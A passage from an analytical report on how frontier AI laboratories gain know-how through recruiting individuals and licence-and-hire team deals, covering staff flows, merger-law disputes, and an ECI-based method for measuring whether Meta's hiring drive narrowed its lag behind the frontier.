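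How much a lone recruit can do also depends on the job. Groysberg and Lee (2009), in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, found that analysts' performance declined only briefly when they joined an existing activity. Analysts hired to start a new one declined for longer unless they brought colleagues. Legal Futures reports similar results from research on British law firms in *Hiring elite lawyers only works for law firms "with other stars"*. A laboratory with a strong pre-training team can therefore reasonably hire one more expert to join it. A laboratory without such a team may have more to learn from its first recruit, but it should expect that person to perform below their old standard for a year or more.

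## Recruiting individual researchers from rivals and universities

A lab that wants to hire one person rather than a whole team can look for a famous researcher, an engineer who recently worked on a large training run, or a new PhD graduate.

| Candidate | What they bring | Main risk for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Established star | Judgment about what to try, and a name that attracts other recruits | May leave early, or may have made their name in a different kind of work |
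| Mid-career engineer from a recent training run | Current methods, lessons from failed experiments, practice at keeping runs alive | May know one part of a system and need the rest of it |
| New doctorate | Ideas from a university group, and a long career ahead | Has never trained a model at frontier scale |

Whether a laboratory should hire an engineer or a researcher with good judgment depends on what it lacks. If its long training runs keep failing, it needs the engineer. If it has plenty of chips but wastes many of them on unproductive experiments, the researcher's judgment may be worth more.

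Employers increasingly prefer experienced candidates. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks job histories, found that 12 large technology companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, while research engineers' share of engineering jobs grew by 28% since 2022. The graduate figure covers every kind of technology job, so demand for people with AI doctorates may have held up better. Recruiters and other human-resources staff make up 9.2% of employees at frontier laboratories, a higher share than at the big technology companies.

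### What candidates want

When recruits are offered shares, the timing can matter as much as the amount. Google and Meta have given AI researchers stock that they can sometimes turn into cash within months, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. A start-up's options could end up worth billions, or nothing. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage over both kinds of employer, because investors expected them to list on the stock market soon and recruits could still get shares beforehand. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* explains that some researchers are also in a hurry because they worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems do more of the work of improving models.

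Computing power can help either established laboratories or start-ups recruit. Established laboratories can buy chips more easily, but they also have to run models for customers. A large laboratory with 2,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, half of them used for research, would have 25 research chips per researcher. A start-up with no customers, 40 researchers and 2,000 chips could offer 50 per researcher. But the start-up could not run a trial that needs 10,000 chips, so a candidate who wants to study training at the largest scale would still do better at the large laboratory.

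Researchers also care about what they work on and whether they can publish it. For *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) spoke to five current and former DeepMind employees, who blamed the recent departures on rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and then had to build products. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, suspects that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing also made it less attractive. If so, the rules slowed the spread of know-how through papers but also sped it up by encouraging researchers to leave. The timing fits, but DeepMind was reorganising around its Gemini models in the same period, so the effect of the rules is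 hard to isolate.

Disagreement about a company's mission can also drive people away. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries instead that new recruits are coming for the money.

Colleagues may be the cheapest way to attract researchers, because one admired recruit can bring several more. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Together they may keep some of the team's shared knowledge that each would have lost by moving alone.

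### Flows between laboratories

Zeki's August 2026 analysis, which Nolan reports, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to about two.

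The table compares Zeki's ratios with older retention figures from SignalFire (2025). Those figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, but Fortune (2025) reports that they cover people hired over the previous two years.

| Laboratory | Hires per departure, Zeki | Still employed after two years, SignalFire |
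|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

Hires per departure is a poor measure of how many people leave, because it rises when a company grows. Imagine two laboratories with 1,000 staff that each lose 100 people in a year. One hires 200 and has a ratio of 2. The other hires 1,100, doubling in size, and has a ratio of 11. Growth equals hires minus departures, so the share of staff who leave is

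d = g / (r − 1)

where d is departures divided by the headcount at the start of the year, g is the growth rate and r is the number of hires per departure. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, departures came to about 7% of Anthropic's starting headcount and 21% of OpenAI's. SignalFire's percentages imply annual losses of about 11% and 18%. OpenAI therefore seems to lose people faster, but by less than the fourfold gap between the two ratios suggests.

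DeepMind's decline is also easy to exaggerate. If two people join for each one who leaves, DeepMind is gaining specialists in language and multimodal models, though perhaps not better ones. Nolan describes a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but at those rates 100 departures would remove about 19 specialists and 200 arrivals would add about 31. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, so it may miss some of the best-known departures, such as that of Jumper, who was a vice-president.

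In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire's researchers expected some of this gap, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that retention is hard to assess at young laboratories. It ranks Meta first among the big companies because two engineers joined for each one who left, although Meta has the lowest two-year retention in the table.

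### The moves of 2026

Reuters reported Jumper's move based on his own announcement. Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, reports that he had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind and left days after Noam Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI. Jumper has not explained his decision. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, doubts that money was the main reason and thinks Anthropic offered better scientific opportunities. Jumper's best-known work is on proteins, and Anthropic wants to do more biology, so his move is weak evidence that know-how for training language models reached Anthropic. *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May. His job is much closer to training language models.

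Thinking Machines Lab has both hired researchers from rivals and lost them to rivals. By February 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired about 30 researchers for it, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. The company raised about $2 billion that July. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late in the year. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were returning, along with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team. Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph, who disputes its reasons. In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was damaging her health and she wanted a more focused job. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within days she had rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement,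 in which AI systems help to build better ones.

By then only two of Thinking Machines Lab's six co-founders remained, and 13 of its 42 founding staff had left, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). About 69% of the founding staff had stayed for the 17 months since the company's public launch. The company lost staff somewhat faster than OpenAI, which kept 67% over two years, and its loss of co-founders was far more severe.

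A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money, though unclear product plans had also frustrated some staff. The researcher also suggested that OpenAI saw a chance to disrupt the start-up's fundraising. If so, OpenAI stood to gain from these hires even if they brought no new know-how. They probably did bring some, since they had learned things while they were away and, like Tay at Google, were returning to familiar colleagues and systems.

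### What changes when academics leave

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings from 2001 to 2021, because publication records don't show where people work after they stop publishing. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

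Young researchers drove the increase in departures from universities. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left for industry rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, the growth came from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 at about that time, so some of the apparent shift towards older firms may reflect Google's move into that category. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

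The pay gap widened most at the top. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The industry figure excludes unexercised options and predates ChatGPT, so it probably understates the pay universities now have to compete with.

To find out what changes after a move, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with people who moved to another university. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs. In simplified form, the equation was

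y = person effect + (field, age and year) effect + Σ βₖDₖ + error

where y is an outcome such as the number of papers, and Dₖ is 1 for someone who moved to industry and is k years from the move. Each βₖ measures how far the gap between the groups has changed since the year before the move. Three years afterwards, the coefficient was −1.04 for papers and 1.84 for patents. Because the model works in logarithms, these mean about 65% fewer papers (e⁻¹·⁰⁴ − 1) and 530% more patents (e¹·⁸⁴ − 1). Earnings rose by 63% relative to those who stayed in universities.

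The two groups had similar trends before they moved, which makes the comparison more convincing. But researchers with a patentable idea may choose industry because of it. "Industry" here also means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals. Frontier laboratories keep their algorithmic secrets out of patents, so patents probably make up for less of what outsiders lose from the missing papers than these averages suggest. Once a professor joins such a laboratory, rivals may be more likely to learn of a new discovery from a departing colleague than from the professor's next paper.

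### What spreads without a hire

Recruiters can learn from candidates they never hire. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple code names to extract confidential information from job candidates. Whether or not OpenAI did this, the method could work because a candidate who hears the right code name may assume that the interviewer already knows about the project, and speak more freely.

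A laboratory that interviews ten people from a rival team hears ten accounts of that team's work, even if it hires only one of them. Even discreet candidates may reveal which problems took up their time. Information can also flow the other way, since a candidate who turns down the job returns to the rival team knowing what the laboratory wants to build. Recruiters can reduce the risk to both sides by giving candidates a new problem to solve instead of asking about their last project.

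Academics can also work for a company without leaving their university. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Both figures are undercounts because the records leave out most consulting work.

Friendships between researchers are harder to count than job moves. Most of the first researchers at Thinking Machines had worked at OpenAI, so they presumably had former colleagues there to talk to. As with the semiconductor engineers, know-how could pass back to the old employer through these conversations. A dataset of job moves would miss that exchange or record it as a flow in the wrong direction.

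### How recruitment fails

Some recruits leave before they can be useful. Zoph led post-training research during his first period at OpenAI. When he returned in January, OpenAI put him in charge of selling to businesses, and by June he had left, Kahn reports. In August he announced he was joining Google DeepMind to work on reinforcement learning and post-training, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). He may have had other reasons for leaving, but an employer should notice when a recruit's job is far from the work that made them worth hiring.

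Short stays are most costly when an employer is paying for judgment, since a recruit can pass on a short technical fact in the first week. In the earlier worked example, good advice on experiments saved $10 million a quarter, so a recruit who stayed five months would save about $17 million. Meta reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and several of its recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Someone who changes employer twice in a year can also spread what they know to two new laboratories, and bring the second anything they learned at the first.

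High offers can upset existing staff. OODA Loop reports that Amodei has refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff because it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Matching could also be expensive. If a laboratory raises one researcher's pay by $8 million and then has to give ten colleagues the same raise, the cost rises from $8 million to $88 million. Anthropic's high retention does not prove that refusing works, since its staff also held shares that they could expect to become much more valuable.

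A manager may get little warning of a departure. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said Zoph's return had been in the works for several weeks. By her account, he told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and OpenAI announced the hire that Wednesday. Managers therefore have to look for earlier signs, such as complaints about the company's direction, disputes over computing power, or a sudden interest in when shares vest. The first sign of trouble with a new recruit may be that they still lack the chips or the role they came for. Existing staff may start asking for pay reviews at about the same time.

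A close colleague's departure is a more urgent sign that a researcher may leave. The day after OpenAI announced its three hires, news came that at least two more researchers were leaving Thinking Machines. When a star resigns, a manager should speak to their closest collaborators that day, because the rival may already have called them.

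## Moving a team through a licence-and-hire deal

In a licence-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acquihire, a firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Several of the largest technology companies have made such deals since 2024. A laboratory that wants a whole team can also recruit its members one by one, but rivals may hire some of them first, and the team's code stays with the old employer. Buying the company brings both the team and its code, but may take a year or more if competition authorities investigate.

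In the acquihires common in Silicon Valley in the 2010s, a company that mainly wanted a start-up's engineers bought the whole start-up. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that founders gained more prestige from selling a company than from quitting it, and wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. Engineers could also pay tax on their proceeds as capital gains instead of wages. Every shareholder received money in proportion to their shares, whereas in a licence-and-hire deal more of the money can go to the people who leave.

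### The parts of the deal

1. **Job offers.** The buyer chooses the founders, researchers and engineers it wants, and usually designs their pay to reward staying.
2. **Licence.** The buyer gets the right to use the start-up's technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others.
3. **Waiver.** The start-up promises not to sue the buyer for taking its staff.
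4. **Payment to investors.** The start-up passes on some or all of the fee, as dividends or by buying back shares.
5. **The company left behind.** It keeps its legal existence, its technology and the staff who did not move.

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, which was building its own large language models, had all five parts. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. It paid about $650 million, made up of $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver.

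The price of such a deal can differ greatly from what investors receive. According to an analysis that Hutchinson cites, Inflection's early investors were to get 1.5 times their $225 million and later investors 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. The total is about $1.77 billion, 2.7 times what Microsoft paid. If the figures are right, most of the money had to come from elsewhere, such as cash that Inflection had not yet spent.

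### Why a buyer pays for a licence as well as people

Hutchinson thinks the licence mainly protects the deal from lawsuits. A start-up's directors have legal duties to its investors, who could sue if the founders simply left and took most of the company's value with them. A licence fee gives the investors some money and lets the directors describe the deal as an ordinary sale of rights.

*Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, gives a more technical reason for the licence. A team's knowledge is often built into code, tools and algorithms that the start-up owns, and without a licence the team would have to rebuild them.

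Unlike Anthropic's founders, who had to rebuild their tools, a team that moves in a licence-and-hire deal can bring its software. The deal can also include data pipelines, evaluation suites and records of failed experiments, if the licence covers them. A buyer should ask explicitly for the experiment records. The deal will not supply computing power, and the team may have to adapt its software to the buyer's machines.

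Buyers vary in how much they use the technology they license. Google employees told the Wall Street Journal that they did not know what the company would do with the technology it licensed from the chatbot company Character.AI. Nvidia, by contrast, licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and announced a processor containing it less than three months later, according to a letter two US senators sent Nvidia about the deal (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026).

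Warren and Blumenthal also argue that Groq's licence is now worth less to anyone else, because the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. Groq's valuation is some evidence for this. Investors valued the company at about $7 billion a few months before the deal and at $3.5 billion in August 2026, although it still owned its technology. But part of that fall could be because Nvidia can now use the same technology, or because Groq changed what it sells.

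In January 2026 the legal scholar Alexandros Kazimirov wrote that Nvidia should have to explain why a licence alone was not enough. A good answer would help to show how much of the know-how Groq's people held and how much was in its designs. The deal alone cannot show this, because Nvidia may have had legal reasons for combining a licence with hiring.

### The main deals

The figures below come mainly from Hutchinson, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the competition agencies, and Dina (2026), *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*.

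| Start-up, buyer and date | Price | People who moved | Rights obtained | Remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all staff | Non-exclusive licence, waiver | Turned from large models to applications |
| Adept, Amazon, June 2024 | Not stated; investors recovered their $414 million | Co-founders and much of the core team | Non-exclusive licence | New management; accounts of its survival conflict |
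| Covariant, Amazon, 2024 | Not stated | Three co-founders | Non-exclusive licence | Continued as a separate company |
| Character.AI, Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both co-founders and several others | Non-exclusive licence | Still operating, on applications |
| Windsurf, Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, another co-founder, research and development staff | Non-exclusive licence | Cognition bought it the same month |
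| Groq, Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder, president, core engineers | Non-exclusive licence | Runs a cloud service |
| Poolside, Nvidia, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 staff | Non-exclusive licence | Founders remain and plan a new direction |

Hutchinson describes Adept as still operating, while Kazimirov wrote that only Character.AI had stayed in business among the three companies that made deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024. Either way, companies that trained their own models have generally fared poorly after these deals. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all moved from training large language models to building applications on them.

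Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, was a variant. Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the company. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to the other investors, because Meta shares their interest in the company's value. But the deal probably damaged Scale's business. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor. Within weeks, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

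The Poolside deal came closest to moving a complete model-training team. Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, had told Latent Space that fewer than 70 people built its model and fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, including Kant, contributed to the wider effort. Nvidia's 109 offers therefore covered nearly all of the wider group. In most of the earlier deals, the founders left and many employees stayed, but Poolside's three founders are staying. Nvidia also licensed the software that Poolside used to build its models.

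In its letter to investors, Poolside blames a shortage of computing power. The company had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 advanced Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The founders believed 10,000 to 20,000 of these chips would have let them rival current frontier models, but that the next year's models would need more than ten times as many. If they were right, Poolside had the know-how but could not afford to use it, and Nvidia could supply the chips. However, founders explaining a retreat to their investors have a reason to blame money instead of the model.

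Poolside intends to pay the $6 billion licence fee to its investors by the end of 2027, and Nvidia will pay its new employees separately. Dividing the fee by 109 people, which gives $55 million each, therefore doesn't produce a meaningful price per person.

Nvidia has used the same approach with other companies. It paid more than $900 million in September 2025 to license technology from the chip-networking company Enfabrica and hire its chief executive and other staff. Axios reports that in June 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another inventor of the transformer.

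### Google, Character.AI and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer left Google in frustration and co-founded Character.AI. Google's August 2024 deal brought Shazeer back, along with co-founder Daniel De Freitas and several colleagues. In June 2026, Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI.

Google's $2.7 billion paid for the licence and the other recruits as well as Shazeer, and it gave Character.AI's investors a reported 2.5 times their money. Dividing the full price by 22 months gives $123 million a month, which therefore overstates what Shazeer alone cost Google. Nobody outside the deal knows how much of the price to attribute to him, so the table gives results for several possible fractions.

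| Share of the price attributed to Shazeer | Cost per quarter over 22 months |
|---|---|
| 100% | $368 million |
| 50% | $184 million |
| 25% | $92 million |
| 10% | $37 million |

These figures leave out any later salary and shares. If good advice lets a team skip 5% of its experiments, as in the earlier example, Shazeer would have had to guide experiments costing about $1.8 billion a quarter to save $92 million. A company of Google's size could conceivably spend that much, so the price was not necessarily absurd, but this does not show that the savings happened.

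The price shows that Google expected the whole package to be worth at least $2.7 billion. Since Google's employees saw little use for the licensed technology, most of that value probably lay in the people and in a settlement the investors would accept. The deal also shows that even a very large payment may not keep a researcher for two years.

The deal may still have been worth the money to Google, even though Shazeer left. Former colleagues keep what they learned from Shazeer, and other recruits from Character.AI may have stayed. Google's models improved a great deal in those 22 months, but many other people worked on them, with growing amounts of computing power. Google may also have valued keeping Shazeer away from rivals during that time.

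The 2024 price also does not measure what OpenAI gained when Shazeer joined in 2026. By then, his most valuable knowledge was probably about Google's recent methods rather than Character.AI's old ones. Axios describes the move as a defection from one laboratory to another, not another deal for a team, so OpenAI got Shazeer's judgment and memory but no right to use Google's code.

Other buyers should also expect departures. Competition on the Merits points to evidence that people who arrive through acquihires leave at much higher rates than other workers. They may leave because they liked working at a start-up, and a founder who has already made a fortune has less reason to wait for the next payment. A buyer can protect itself by making sure several recruits understand each important part of the licensed technology, and by having them teach existing staff early.

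### The dispute over merger law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice before completing most large acquisitions. Companies then have to wait while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The threshold for notification in 2026 is $133.9 million.

The law covers purchases of shares or assets. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the FTC's notification office has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever its price. Hiring people does not require notification either. Nvidia could therefore complete its $20 billion deal with Groq without filing anything.

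Critics respond by citing Rule 801.90, which requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal cited the rule in their letter to the agencies. They called the deals de facto mergers and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

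HSF Kramer replies that the agencies have used the rule against disguised purchases. In 2016, for example, Canon paid $6.1 billion for a Toshiba medical business before notifying the US agencies. A specially created company held the voting shares until Canon had clearance, but Canon already bore the financial risk. Without the intermediate steps, that deal was a purchase, whereas a licence-and-hire deal would still be only a licence and some employment contracts. HSF Kramer allows for exceptions. If a start-up dissolves after granting a "non-exclusive" licence, for instance, the buyer may in practice have exclusive rights.

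FTC staff set out a test after the Canon case that is harder for buyers to pass. It depends on whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying notification. The newsletter *Competition on the Merits* defends licence-and-hire deals, yet it names quick and certain completion as their main business benefit, and part of that speed comes from skipping the waiting period. In the newsletter's view, most of these companies would have chosen the same structure anyway. A panellist quoted in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* said that buyers also avoid a start-up's liabilities and unwanted assets, which may have been another reason for the choice. A company's internal messages about why it rejected an ordinary purchase could be decisive evidence.

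The agencies can also challenge a deal that nobody had to report. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. In a September 2026 article, the National Association of Attorneys General argues that Section 7 is well suited to deals involving start-ups because courts must predict a deal's effect on competition. The Supreme Court once decided that a coal producer's past output overstated its future strength, because it had few uncommitted reserves left. A start-up's small sales could instead understate how strong a competitor it might become. The association also accepts that moving engineers and licensing their work can speed up innovation.

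But Section 7 also applies to acquisitions of shares or assets. An agency would still have to persuade a court that a non-exclusive licence and a group of resignations amount to an acquisition. That would be easier to show for Meta's deal with Scale AI, because Meta bought shares.

A challenge could also be hard to win after a deal has closed. Competition on the Merits says that courts then tend to want evidence of actual harm instead of a forecast. The newsletter suggests that a court could separate the companies fairly easily, since they have not combined any factories. Kazimirov is less optimistic, because enforcers cannot use court orders to restrict where people work. His argument is stronger when it comes to know-how, because a court might cancel a licence but cannot make engineers return to a start-up or undo what they have taught their new colleagues.

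FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries instead that a company may hire people mainly to keep them from its rivals. Competition on the Merits replies that employees, unlike machines, can leave. Shazeer did, but only after 22 months, a long time in AI.

### What regulators have done

The FTC began looking into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, but Hutchinson reports that both inquiries appear to have stalled after the change of president. By May 2025 the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI.

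Officials became more openly critical in 2026. In January, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work". He said that no single rule could decide when hiring a team becomes a reportable acquisition, and that the FTC might issue guidance (law firm Mintz, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*). In March, an FTC official warned that companies could break the law by failing to notify the agencies (Kowarski 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid notification (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

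These warnings are hard to reconcile with the notification office's long-standing view of non-exclusive licences. They also came while merger enforcement was in flux. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes more permissive treatment of American technology mergers, the abrupt departure of the Justice Department's antitrust chief, and a court ruling that struck down the FTC's expanded notification rules. That ruling did not remove the basic duty to notify.

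The Justice Department has gone further in the Groq case. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department opened an inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Past fines have been small enough to give buyers little to fear. Canon and Toshiba together paid $5 million, less than 0.1% of the price of their deal, and the same proportion of the $20 billion Groq deal would be about $16 million. Nvidia agreed its deal with Poolside during the Groq inquiry.

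Some authorities abroad define a merger more broadly. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger it could review, but cleared the deal. The law firm Torys, in *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026), reports that the European Commission is encouraging EU countries to refer such deals to it even when they fall below the usual thresholds. Canada's Competition Bureau has not specifically addressed these deals, but Torys thinks Canadian law could cover some. A buyer that avoids having to notify US regulators may therefore still have to defend the deal elsewhere.

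## Judging whether new recruits improved a laboratory's models

However a laboratory recruits, its models will almost certainly be better a year later, because nearly every laboratory's models improve in that time. To judge whether the models are better than they would have been without the recruits, an evaluator has to compare the laboratory's progress with its rivals' and check what else changed while the recruits were settling in.

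### Working out the lag in months

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, but differences between scores are meaningful. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

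Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates makes it possible to express a laboratory's position in months. If its best released model on date t has a score of s, its lag is

L(t) = t − F(s)

where F(s) is the date on which any laboratory first released a model scoring at least s. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scores 133.0, on 6 April 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that score on 12 September 2024, so Meta was just under seven months behind.

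Between releases, the lag grows by a month every month. Anyone who measures it the day before a big release and again the day after will see a dramatic improvement, whoever trained the model. It is fairer to compare one release with another, or to measure several laboratories on the same dates. With the same dates, the months gained relative to similar laboratories are

G = (C₂ − C₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

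where L₁ and L₂ are the laboratory's lags before and after the hiring, and C₁ and C₂ are the average lags of laboratories that did not go on a similar hiring drive.

A positive G means that something improved, but not that the recruits caused it. More computing power, better data, newly published methods or distillation from a rival's model could have improved the models over the same months. Laboratories also tend to look for new people after an unusually bad release, and the next release would probably have been better anyway.

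Scores also change over time because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. In 2026 it adopted a new statistical method, which gives better estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. An evaluator should therefore take every score from the same edition of the table.

### Meta's recovery

Llama 4 was a failure. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta had boosted the model's published test results by using specialised versions that it never released. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang through its deal with Scale AI and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

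Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also offered about $1 billion to buy Thinking Machines. When Murati refused, Meta recruited its founding team members one at a time. One of them, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly received $1.5 billion over six years.

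Meta also lost people, including several of the new recruits within months. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs in AI research and infrastructure. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, whose founding team came almost entirely from Meta's AI research organisation. Any benefit from the recruits is therefore net of whatever harm these departures did.

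Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, came out on 8 April 2026. The scores below come from one Epoch AI table.

| Meta's best model | ECI score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, at release in July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 month |
| Llama 4 Maverick, at release in April 2025 | 133.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the day before Muse Spark | 133.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 19 months |
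| Muse Spark, at release in April 2026 | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1, at release in July 2026 | 154.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7 months |

Meta's lag fell from 19 months to 5, mostly because it released a new flagship after a year without one. Measured at each release, the lag went from 7 months to 5, and then back to 7.

The one-month lag in July 2024 is the least reliable figure in the table. The best score had barely risen in the previous year, so a small difference in score makes a large difference to the lag. If Llama 3.1 had scored three points lower, still within Epoch AI's margin of error, it would have been 16 months behind. Even so, Meta was probably closer to the frontier in 2024 than it was with Llama 4, so some of its later recovery may have been a return to its earlier position.

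Muse Spark's position is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives it a score of 155.1 in another table, which would put it only two months behind. But the 90% ranges in the main table correspond to lags of about one to five months for Muse Spark and seven to eleven for Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta very likely improved between the two models.

### Comparing Meta with similar laboratories

No frontier laboratory stopped hiring in 2025, so the comparison can only show whether Meta did better than laboratories that hired less aggressively. These are the lags in months on three dates:

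| Laboratory | 30 April 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| xAI | 4.4 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Alibaba | 4.4 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | 4.4 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Mistral | 11.6 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Average without Meta | 6.2 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

By April 2026 the other four laboratories had fallen a further 3.6 months behind the frontier on average, while Meta had moved 2.2 months closer, so G was about 6 months. By the end of July, G was about 4 months, or 3 without Mistral. Four of the July figures are identical because those laboratories' best models have similar scores, and the frontier first passed all of those scores in December 2025.

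Moving the comparison date by a few days can change these results a lot. DeepSeek released a new model on 31 July itself, and a day earlier it would have been nearly 12 months behind. Mistral released one on 7 May 2025 that cut its lag to 8 months, so the April 2025 figure makes Mistral look weaker than it was. A gain of three to six months is a reasonable but imprecise summary for Meta.

That gain brought Meta level with several rivals but not into the lead. Chinese laboratories have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Meta's lag in July was about the same, while Moonshot's was shorter, at about five months.

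### Recruits, or money and computing power?

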